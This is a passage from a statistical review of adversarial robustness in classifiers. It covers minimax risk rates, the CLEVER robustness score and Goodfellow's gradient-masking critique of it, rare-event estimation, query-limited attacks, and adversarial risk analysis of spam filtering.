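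In the one-dimensional Gaussian example with radius 0.5, sign(x) has zero standard excess risk and a susceptibility of 24.2%. The inequality bounds its adversarial excess risk between 12.1% and 24.2%. The exact value is 15.0%, which equals the boundary term.

### Three regimes

A rate for classification also depends on how many inputs are ambiguous. The margin condition limits them:

$$P\big(|\eta(X)-\tfrac12|\le t\big)\le C\,t^{\alpha}\quad\text{for all } t>0 .$$

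A larger α means fewer inputs with nearly even odds. If the analyst can estimate η to within δ = n^(−β/(2β+d)), mistakes occur mostly where η is within about δ of ½. Such inputs have probability of order δ^α, and a mistake at any one of them raises its probability of misclassification by at most about 2δ. The ordinary classification rate is therefore δ^(1+α).

Zhang, Peng and Yang prove that the minimax adversarial excess risk is of order

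$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}+\psi(\varepsilon),$$

where the attack term ψ(ε) is

- ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) if αβ < 1,
- ε log(e/ε) if αβ = 1 and β > 1,
- ε if αβ > 1, or if αβ = 1 and β ≤ 1.

The attack term comes from an argument called "erase or retain". Suppose η is above ½ except in a narrow strip of width h, where it dips below ½ by about h^β. A classifier can erase the strip by predicting 1 throughout. This raises the probability of error above its minimum by order h^β on a share h of the inputs, which adds order h^(β+1) to the overall error. Or the classifier can retain the strip by predicting 0 there. The attacker can then move inputs within ε of the strip's boundary across it, which adds error of order ε. Every such strip therefore adds at least about min(h^(β+1), ε) to the overall error.

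The strips do the most damage when the two losses are equal, at h = ε^(1/(β+1)). The margin condition limits their total probability to order h^(αβ), so there can be at most about h^(αβ−1) strips. Multiplying this number by ε gives the attack term for αβ < 1. If αβ > 1, the condition allows only a single crossing at a fixed scale, which adds a loss of ε. In the case with the logarithm, the distribution can have one strip at each of about log(1/ε) different scales, each adding a loss of ε.

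For β = 1, α = 0.5 and two inputs, the statistical term is n^(−0.375) and the attack term is ε^0.75. They are equal at ε = n^(−1/2). The table sets all constants to 1.

| Observations n | Statistical term | Critical radius | Sum of both terms at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.1 | 0.209 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.063 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.037 |

With 10,000 observations, the critical radius is 0.01, a tenth of the value for regression with the same β and d. The hardest distribution at that radius has about three strips of width 0.1, each adding 0.01 to the loss. Raising n from 10,000 to a million reduces the statistical term by more than 80% but the sum by only 41%.

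The attack term remains even for an analyst who knows the distribution, because the excess is measured from the best standard risk. This excess is the sum of two parts, the fitted classifier's excess over the best achievable adversarial risk and the gap between that risk and the best standard risk. Above the critical radius the gap can dominate, and the theorem then gives only an upper bound on the first part. Hanneke and Shaeiri measure excess over the lowest adversarial risk in their class, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

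Much of the attack term arises because the attacker knows the fitted classifier. Yue Xing, Qifan Song and Guang Cheng (2021) studied random perturbations and a prescribed attack based on the true η, neither of which depends on the fitted classifier. For such attacks, according to Zhang, Peng and Yang, the attack term is ε^(β(1+α)) when β ≤ 1. In the worked case this is ε^1.5, or 0.001 at radius 0.01, compared with 0.032 for the worst-case attack.

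The full theorem also allows η to have a different smoothness along each coordinate. The statistical term then depends on the harmonic mean of the smoothness exponents, but the attack term depends only on the smallest. With α = 0.5 and two inputs of smoothness 0.5, the statistical exponent is 0.25. Raising the second input's smoothness to 1 improves the statistical exponent to 0.30, while the attack term stays at ε^0.5.

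### Why classification calls for more smoothing

Zhang, Peng and Yang also fit polynomials in cells, and predict 1 where the fitted value is at least ½. If η is equally smooth in every direction, their bandwidth is of order

$$h\asymp\max\big(\varepsilon^{1/(\beta+1)},\ n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}\big).$$

For β = 1, two inputs, 10,000 observations and ε = 0.04, the regression bandwidth stays at its ordinary value of 0.1, while the classification bandwidth doubles to 0.2.

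This is because keeping a weak feature does far more harm in classification than in regression, where it adds only a small error. If η is 0.49 at some point, predicting 1 instead of 0 raises the error probability there by only two percentage points. But if an attacker can change the predicted label, the error probability rises from 49% to 100%. A classifier should therefore ignore weak features even when they are much wider than ε.

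To choose the bandwidth without knowing β, the analyst holds out about n/log n observations (1,086 when n = 10,000), fits classifiers with many bandwidths to the rest, and keeps the one with the lowest adversarial risk on the held-out data. This attains the minimax rate with no logarithmic loss if αβ < d. Unlike the adaptive regression estimator, this procedure requires ε to be known. In practice, Zhang, Peng and Yang repeat the selection over 11 random splits and take a majority vote.

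They tested the vote on 569 breast tumours, classified as benign or malignant from three measurements. They rank-transformed the inputs to [0, 1], trained each method at radius 0.08 and attacked it at 17 radii from 0 to 0.08. The average test error was 6.35% for the new method, 6.79% for adversarial training with projected gradient descent, and 7.01% for TRADES. The standard errors are just under 0.2 points, but they describe variation over 100 splits of the same 569 cases, so they understate the uncertainty about new patients. The new method is competitive on this small problem, but the result does not show that it is better.

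### The price of standard accuracy

More smoothing lowers susceptibility but can raise the standard risk. Zhang, Peng and Yang quantify this by allowing only classifiers whose standard excess risk is at most a budget b for every distribution in the class. For β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1, the best achievable adversarial excess risk is the statistical term plus an attack term of order

$$\begin{cases}\varepsilon^{\alpha\beta} & \text{if } b\le\varepsilon^{\beta(1+\alpha)},\\[2pt] \varepsilon\,b^{-(1-\alpha\beta)/(\beta(1+\alpha))} & \text{if } \varepsilon^{\beta(1+\alpha)}<b\le\varepsilon^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)},\\[2pt] \varepsilon^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)} & \text{for larger } b .\end{cases}$$

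The budget must be at least of the order of the ordinary rate, since no classifier can meet a smaller budget. The table uses the worked example, with a million observations, ε = 0.04 and constants again set to 1.

| Budget b for standard excess risk | Attack term |
|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.200 |
| 0.01 | 0.186 |
| 0.03 | 0.129 |
| 0.09 or more | 0.089 |

Under a tight budget, the classifier has to follow η so closely that an attacker can exploit nearly every input where η is within about ε^β of ½. A larger budget permits wider cells, which erase the narrower strips. Once the bandwidth reaches ε^(1/(β+1)), further smoothing does not help.

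For radii that shrink with n but stay well above the critical radius, no classifier attains both the best standard rate and the best adversarial rate. Attaining the best standard rate can worsen the adversarial rate by a factor that grows very slowly with n. In an example with one input, β = 1, α = 0.5 and ε = n^(−1/2), a classifier with the best standard rate is limited to an adversarial rate of n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−3/8). That factor is n^(1/24), which is less than 1.8 for a million observations. The theorem concerns the hardest distributions in the class. Some distributions, such as two equally common Gaussian classes with the same spherical covariance, have no trade-off.

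In regression, by contrast, the adaptive estimator is within a logarithmic factor of the best rate both with and without an attack, so any trade-off in rates is at most logarithmic.

### What the assumptions leave out about images

All these rates assume that inputs fill the cube, with a density bounded away from zero. If small colour images, with 3,072 values each, were distributed this way, random static would be far more common than photographs. With β = 1 and α = 0.5, the statistical term for 50,000 images would be 0.995, and halving it would take about 10^617 times as many images. Even with α = 1, a rate of n^(−1/2) would require β = 1,536, meaning bounded derivatives of η up to order 1,535. Networks trained on 50,000 images do far better than these rates imply, so they must exploit structure that the assumptions omit.

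One possibility is that images lie near a set of much lower dimension. The ordinary rate might then depend on that dimension instead of 3,072, but the attack would also change. These theorems assume that the attacker stays inside the cube, where training observations eventually surround every point. An attacker who can leave the lower-dimensional set reaches inputs with no observations nearby. If the analyst knew the set exactly, projecting inputs onto it would leave the order of the attack term unchanged. For photographs, the analyst would have to estimate the set, and the theorems do not include the estimation error.

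The density assumption also excludes well-separated classes. If η is continuous and inputs fill the cube, η can cross ½ only at inputs that can occur and whose labels are ambiguous. Attacks then increase every classifier's error by at least order ε, unless the classifier assigns every input to the same class. If the classes were more than 2ε apart, a classifier could avoid this added error completely.

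Finally, the rates omit constants that depend on the dimension and on L, and they apply as n grows and ε shrinks with the dimension fixed. The classification theorem covers Euclidean radii up to 1, but an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on a small colour image can have a Euclidean length of 1.74. The theory fits tables with a few continuous measurements much better. Even there, if two measurements are strongly correlated, some combinations of their values still have almost no data after a rank transformation makes each measurement roughly uniform.

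## Open problems for statisticians

Li and colleagues ended their 2021 review with three problems for statisticians. They asked for a score that measures how robust a defence is, an attack that makes the best use of a limited number of queries, and an account of the statistical properties of adversarial examples. All three are still open, and others have emerged from newer theory.

### A score like the breakdown point

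Li and colleagues expect several reasonable ways to define a robustness score, one for each type of attack. They would trust a defence that scores well on all of them.

The closest counterpart of the breakdown point is the smallest radius at which an attacker makes the classifier useless:

$$\varepsilon^*(c)=\inf\{\varepsilon:\ R_\varepsilon(c)\ge R_{\text{const}}\},$$

where R_const is the error rate of the best rule that ignores the input. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, sign(x) breaks down at ε = 1, where its adversarial risk reaches 50%.

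The median has a breakdown point of about ½ whatever the data and their units, whereas the radius ε* depends on the norm, the scale of the inputs and their distribution, so it can rank classifiers only on the same data. The radius is also hard to compute. Exact verification of a neural network is NP-hard, and no known algorithm quickly finds the smallest successful change D for every network and input. A practical score therefore has to estimate or bound D, and a defender needs a lower bound.

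### CLEVER

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed the best-known score of this kind. (Hsieh, who co-wrote the 2021 review, also worked on it.) Let g_j(x) = f_y(x) − f_j(x) be the lead of the predicted class y over a rival j. Let L_j be the largest gradient norm of g_j within distance R of x. By the argument behind Lipschitz certificates, the label cannot change to j within the radius

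$$\min\{g_j(x)/L_j,\ R\}.$$

For ℓ2 attacks, the gradient norm is also ℓ2, and for ℓ∞ attacks it is ℓ1. In the three-coordinate logistic example, the gradient is w everywhere, so the ℓ∞ bound is 1.1/3.5 = 0.314, which is the exact distance.

For a network, L_j is unknown, and CLEVER estimates it with extreme-value theory:

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball of radius R = 5 around x, compute the gradient norm at each, and keep the largest.
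2. Repeat this 500 times.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood. Its distribution function is exp{−((a − m)/b)^k} for m < a, so a is the largest value a maximum can take.
4. Use the fitted a as L_j in the bound.

A bounded gradient requires a limit distribution with a finite upper end, and of the three possible limit distributions for maxima, only the reverse Weibull has one. For an untargeted attack, the score is the smallest bound over all rival classes. On Inception-v3, a batch took 8.9 seconds, so 500 batches would take 74 minutes per rival class, but Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

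A lower bound can't exceed the size of a successful attack. The table compares the average ℓ2 score with the average ℓ2 size of Carlini-Wagner attacks that target the runner-up class on the same images.

| Network | Attack | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| MNIST, convolutional, bounded activation | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.262 | 0.599 |
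| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.188 | 0.123 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.287 | 0.234 |

In the first three rows, the score is too high even on average. On Inception-v3, it exceeded the attack's distance for 15% of images with this target and for 25% with the least likely class as the target. Weng and colleagues point out that the excess there was fairly small.

The sampling may explain part of the error. In 3,072 dimensions, a uniform draw from a ball of radius 5 falls within 4.9 of the centre with probability 0.98³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻²⁷. All 512,000 points therefore lie near the edge of the ball, while the attack on the small CIFAR-10 network needed a change of only 0.26. If the gradient is steepest near the image, the sample will miss it. Weng and colleagues' Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests did not reject the Weibull fit at the 5% level for at least 93% of images, but a good fit to the sampled maxima gives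 little information about gradients where no points were drawn.

### Goodfellow's counterexample

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) shows that the score can be wrong by any amount. He passes the inputs to a vulnerable classifier through a staircase function that rounds each value up to the next multiple of 1/255. This barely changes the predictions but makes the gradient zero at almost every point, so CLEVER estimates L_j as zero and returns its maximum score. For the three-coordinate model, the score would be 5, although an attacker still needs a radius of only about 0.31.

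The theory behind CLEVER requires a limit on how fast the function can change, but the staircase has jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. With 3,072 input values and 512,000 draws, CLEVER would probably miss a ramp that takes up much less than one part in 1.6 billion of each step. The correct Lipschitz bound would then be almost zero, while CLEVER would still return its maximum value.

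Rounding in computer arithmetic also creates such staircases. The gradient of a saturated unit can round to zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. Goodfellow notes that CLEVER's estimate of a bound is not itself a bound.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the score is meant for network designers, who know about any staircase function in the network and can treat it as the identity when computing gradients. On 100 ImageNet images, with the runner-up class as the target, this approach gave an average score of 0.142 for a plain network, 0.102 with coarser pixel values and 0.115 with JPEG compression. The masking no longer raised the score, and they concluded that this answered Goodfellow's concerns.

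The reply answers Goodfellow's objections to CLEVER only for gradient masking that the analyst has already found. Goodfellow had accepted that CLEVER might work for a user who knows about the masking and removes it. Under the reply, CLEVER depends on knowledge of the defence, as an adaptive attack does, and so loses much of its appeal as an attack-independent score. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes to measure the degree of gradient masking in a network, much as validation accuracy reveals overfitting. A reliable measure of this kind would alert analysts to masking they had not yet found.

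A solution would be a score that is provably below D, or exceeds it with at most a stated probability, and is close enough to D to rank large networks. Randomized smoothing provides such a bound, but only for the smoothed classifier, and the radii it certifies are small for ℓ∞ attacks.

### The probability that a random change causes an error

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, measure how common errors are instead of how close the nearest one is. The analyst chooses a distribution for the altered input X′, such as the uniform distribution on the ball around x, and estimates

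$$P\big(s(X')\ge 0\big),\qquad s(x')=\max_{j\neq y}f_j(x')-f_y(x').$$

This probability may be far too small for simple simulation. Webb and colleagues use adaptive multilevel splitting, which turns one rare event into a chain of common ones:

1. Draw N points and compute s at each.
2. Set a level that a chosen share of the points exceed, such as 10%. If this level would be above zero, use zero.
3. Discard the points below the level and resample from the rest until there are N again.
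4. Move each point by several Metropolis-Hastings steps that keep it above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived at each level.

If the true probability is 10⁻⁹, nine levels, each with a conditional probability of 10%, reach it. With 10,000 nearly independent points, the relative standard error is about 9%. With 100 moves per point between levels, this takes about 8 million forward passes, whereas simple simulation would need about 120 billion draws for the same precision. The method does not use gradients, so a staircase does not by itself produce a false zero. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that the method has also been used to estimate failure probabilities for driving policies with many parameters.

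If no point in the ball causes an error, the level never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a threshold, and report a probability of zero. This guarantees only that the final estimate would have been below the threshold. The true probability could be above it if the errors lie in a separate region that the moving points never enter.

Others have made this probability the goal of training or verification. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that real inputs usually come from a non-adversarial distribution, so worst-case robustness is too strict a requirement. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, train classifiers to withstand most perturbations instead of all. With 0-1 loss and a tolerance τ, one can express this by counting an input as an error only if the classifier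 mislabels more than a fraction τ of its perturbations.

Robey and colleagues report that their method balances average and worst-case performance better than adversarial training does, with considerably less computation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds that such classifiers need no more data than ordinary learning and, in the high-dimensional settings it analyses, can match the standard accuracy of the Bayes classifier. The advantage in data now looks smaller, because binomial bagging attains the ordinary distribution-free rate even against the worst case.

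The probability that random noise causes an error is the right measure of robustness to sensor noise, but it can be almost irrelevant to robustness against an attacker, because random changes to many coordinates largely cancel. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 weights of equal size and each input value receives independent uniform noise between −ε and ε. If the margin is seven standard deviations of the resulting change in the score, the noise causes an error about once in a trillion draws, but an attacker can cause one by changing each input value by only 0.073ε.

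### The best attack for a fixed number of queries

In the second problem, the attacker sees only labels and may submit q inputs. Suppose the attacker has a prior distribution over the classifiers that the target might be. After a history H of queries and answers, the best achievable chance of success with q queries left is

$$V_q(H)=\max_z E\big[V_{q-1}(H,z,c(z))\big],\qquad V_0(H)=\max_{x'\in B(x)}P\big(c(x')\ne y\mid H\big).$$

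In Bayesian sequential design, the attacker chooses each query z to make the later queries as useful as possible, then submits the perturbation most likely to succeed. Nobody can solve the resulting recursion for images, because z has thousands of continuous coordinates and the prior over networks is unknown. The best practical attacks, such as Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, mostly query in random directions.

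Even in a simple case, there may be much room for improvement. Suppose the target is linear, with 3,072 weights of equal size and random signs, and the margin is 20% of the largest reduction that an ℓ∞ attacker can achieve. The attack then succeeds if at least 60% of the signs are right. At a point on the decision boundary, nudging one coordinate reveals the sign of its weight. An attacker who learns 614 signs this way and guesses the rest has about an even chance of success, using 614 queries plus a few dozen to find the boundary. By Hoeffding's inequality, no single perturbation fools more than a fraction 2⁻⁸⁸·⁶ of these models, so by the earlier counting argument the attacker needs at least 88 queries, and the optimum lies between these two totals.

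Li and colleagues describe the task as estimating the unknown classifier from carefully chosen design points. But the attacker in this example succeeds while knowing only a fifth of the weights, so a design that estimates the whole model well would waste queries. The criterion should instead be the probability of a successful attack. A solution would be a computable strategy that provably needs at most a constant multiple of the minimum number of queries, under a prior that describes trained networks. Substitute models could be used to estimate that prior, since each is roughly a draw from it.

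### The distribution of adversarial examples

Li and colleagues found little work on the statistical properties of adversarial examples. They list studies of hidden-layer outputs, the variance of those outputs, and the influence of each input feature on the prediction, all three of which led to detectors.

The problem needs a sharper statement because one classifier has many distributions of adversarial examples. In the Gaussian example with radius 0.5, consider inputs from the positive class:

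- An attacker who maximises the loss moves every input by 0.5, and the altered inputs are distributed as N(0.5, 1).
- An attacker who makes the smallest sufficient change moves the 15.0% of inputs between 0 and 0.5 to the boundary and leaves the rest alone. The altered distribution has a spike at zero.
- If each input moves by a random amount and we keep only the errors, the result is a smooth distribution below zero.

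A detector that looks for the spike would catch only the second attacker.

Two of the methods above define a distribution without reference to a particular attack algorithm. Webb and colleagues point out that multilevel splitting produces approximate draws from the distribution of X′ given that it causes an error, and they suggest training on these draws. Kim and Kwon study the attacker's optimal distribution when larger moves are penalised more. They prove that it is unique under their conditions, even with more than two classes, and that the optimal attack computed from a sample converges to the one for the population. This is the strongest result so far, but it describes an attack against the best possible classifier, and a trained network may be far from that.

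A full solution would identify a property that every successful attack on a given class of models must have, including attacks designed to hide it. A detector could then test for that property and be robust. By Tramèr's reduction, this would also give a classifier robust at half the radius, though it might be impractical. In the model with 10,000 weak features, no such property of the inputs exists, because the altered inputs as a whole have the same distribution as clean ones. Any solution must therefore be restricted to specified data distributions.

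### Problems from newer theory

**A training method based on bagging.** Hanneke and Shaeiri leave a practical version of their method to future work. A natural first attempt is to train 11 networks adversarially, each on a random half of the data, and let them vote. With the same number of epochs, this takes 5.5 times the computation of one network, so the fair comparison is a single larger network trained with the same total computation. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that bagging and enlarging a model may be related ways of adding capacity, but do not prove them equivalent. If they are closely related, the vote may have no advantage over the larger network. A convincing result would show that the vote has higher robust accuracy for the same computation, under an attack designed to fool the majority with one input.

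**Usable confidence intervals for adversarial risk.** One of Kim and Kwon's two central limit theorems is centred on the wrong quantity, and the other applies to a risk computed on noisy inputs. Their proof shows that the optimal potentials are Lipschitz, so adding noise shifts the least achievable risk by at most a constant times the noise's average length. Statisticians still need to establish how quickly the noise can shrink as the sample grows while the normal approximation still holds. For a trained network, they also need a bound on the errors that the attack missed. A solution would be a confidence interval for the risk of a specific network, with stated coverage and narrow enough to compare that network with another.

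**Realistic or unknown perturbation sets.** Hanneke and Shaeiri's bounds hold for any perturbation set, but the learner must know the set. The smooth-function rates assume attacks within a ball, and the adaptive classifier also needs the ball's radius. An analyst who defends against rotations, synonym swaps and attacks that don't exist yet has only a rough idea of the set. A solution would give the best rate over a family of sets and the extra error caused by not knowing which one applies.

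Results on contaminated samples suggest that this extra error could be large. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies tests between two known distributions when a share η of the sample is corrupt. For some pairs of distributions on three points, slightly overestimating η increases the required sample size by a factor that is a power of the original size. Slightly underestimating η can make the test fail, with type I and type II error rates that sum to nearly 1. Errors in η of order η² change the required sample size by at most a constant factor. It is an open question whether a small error in the attack radius can do similar damage.

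### An attacker with uncertain aims

Worst-case analysis assumes an attacker who always finds the most harmful change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) recommends adversarial risk analysis instead, which treats the attacker's behaviour as uncertain. According to *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020), the defender puts subjective distributions on the attacker's goals, resources, beliefs and way of reasoning. Standard game theory usually assumes both sides know much of this.

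*Adversarial classification* (2018) applies the idea to an attacker who wants malicious inputs to pass as innocent. The defender draws a utility function and a set of beliefs for the attacker, works out which change that attacker would make, and repeats this many times. The results estimate P(x′ | x, y), the probability that the attacker turns x into x′. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each label for the input that actually arrived:

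$$P(y\mid X'=x')\ \propto\ P(y)\sum_x P(x\mid y)\,P(x'\mid x,y).$$

*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) contrasts this with a classifier that does not account for the attacker and uses P(y | X = x′), as if nobody had changed the input.

Suppose half of all messages are spam, and a suspicious word appears in 80% of spam and 10% of other messages. Spammers remove the word from a share r of the spam that contains it.

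| Share r | Probability of spam, word present | Probability of spam, word absent | Error rate of flagging the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 18% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 40% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 29% | 52% | 53% |
| 1 | 0% | 53% | 55% |

A worst-case analyst assumes r = 1 and ignores the word, which gives an error rate of 50%. A defender who believes that r = 0.5 keeps using the word, which gives an error rate of 35% if the belief is correct and 55% if r is actually 1.

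At r = 0.95, Bayes' rule recommends flagging messages without the word. But spammers who learn of this will leave the word in, and the error rate will rise to 85%. The defender therefore also has to model what the attacker believes about the classifier. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) sets out what the defender must assume, namely the forms of the attacker's utility function and beliefs about outcomes, and a distribution for the unknown parameters of both. Data on past fraud or spam may inform these choices, but no such data exist for a new kind of attacker.

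The defender can rely less on a single prior by reporting the error rate over a range of priors. If the defender will say only that r lies between 0.3 and 0.7, flagging the word has an error rate between 27% and 43%, which is still better than ignoring it. If r could be anything from 0 to 1, the upper limit rises to 55%, and the worst-case analyst's choice has the lower maximum error. For images, the attacker chooses among a continuum of perturbations, and a comparable calculation would need a credible set of priors over all of them.
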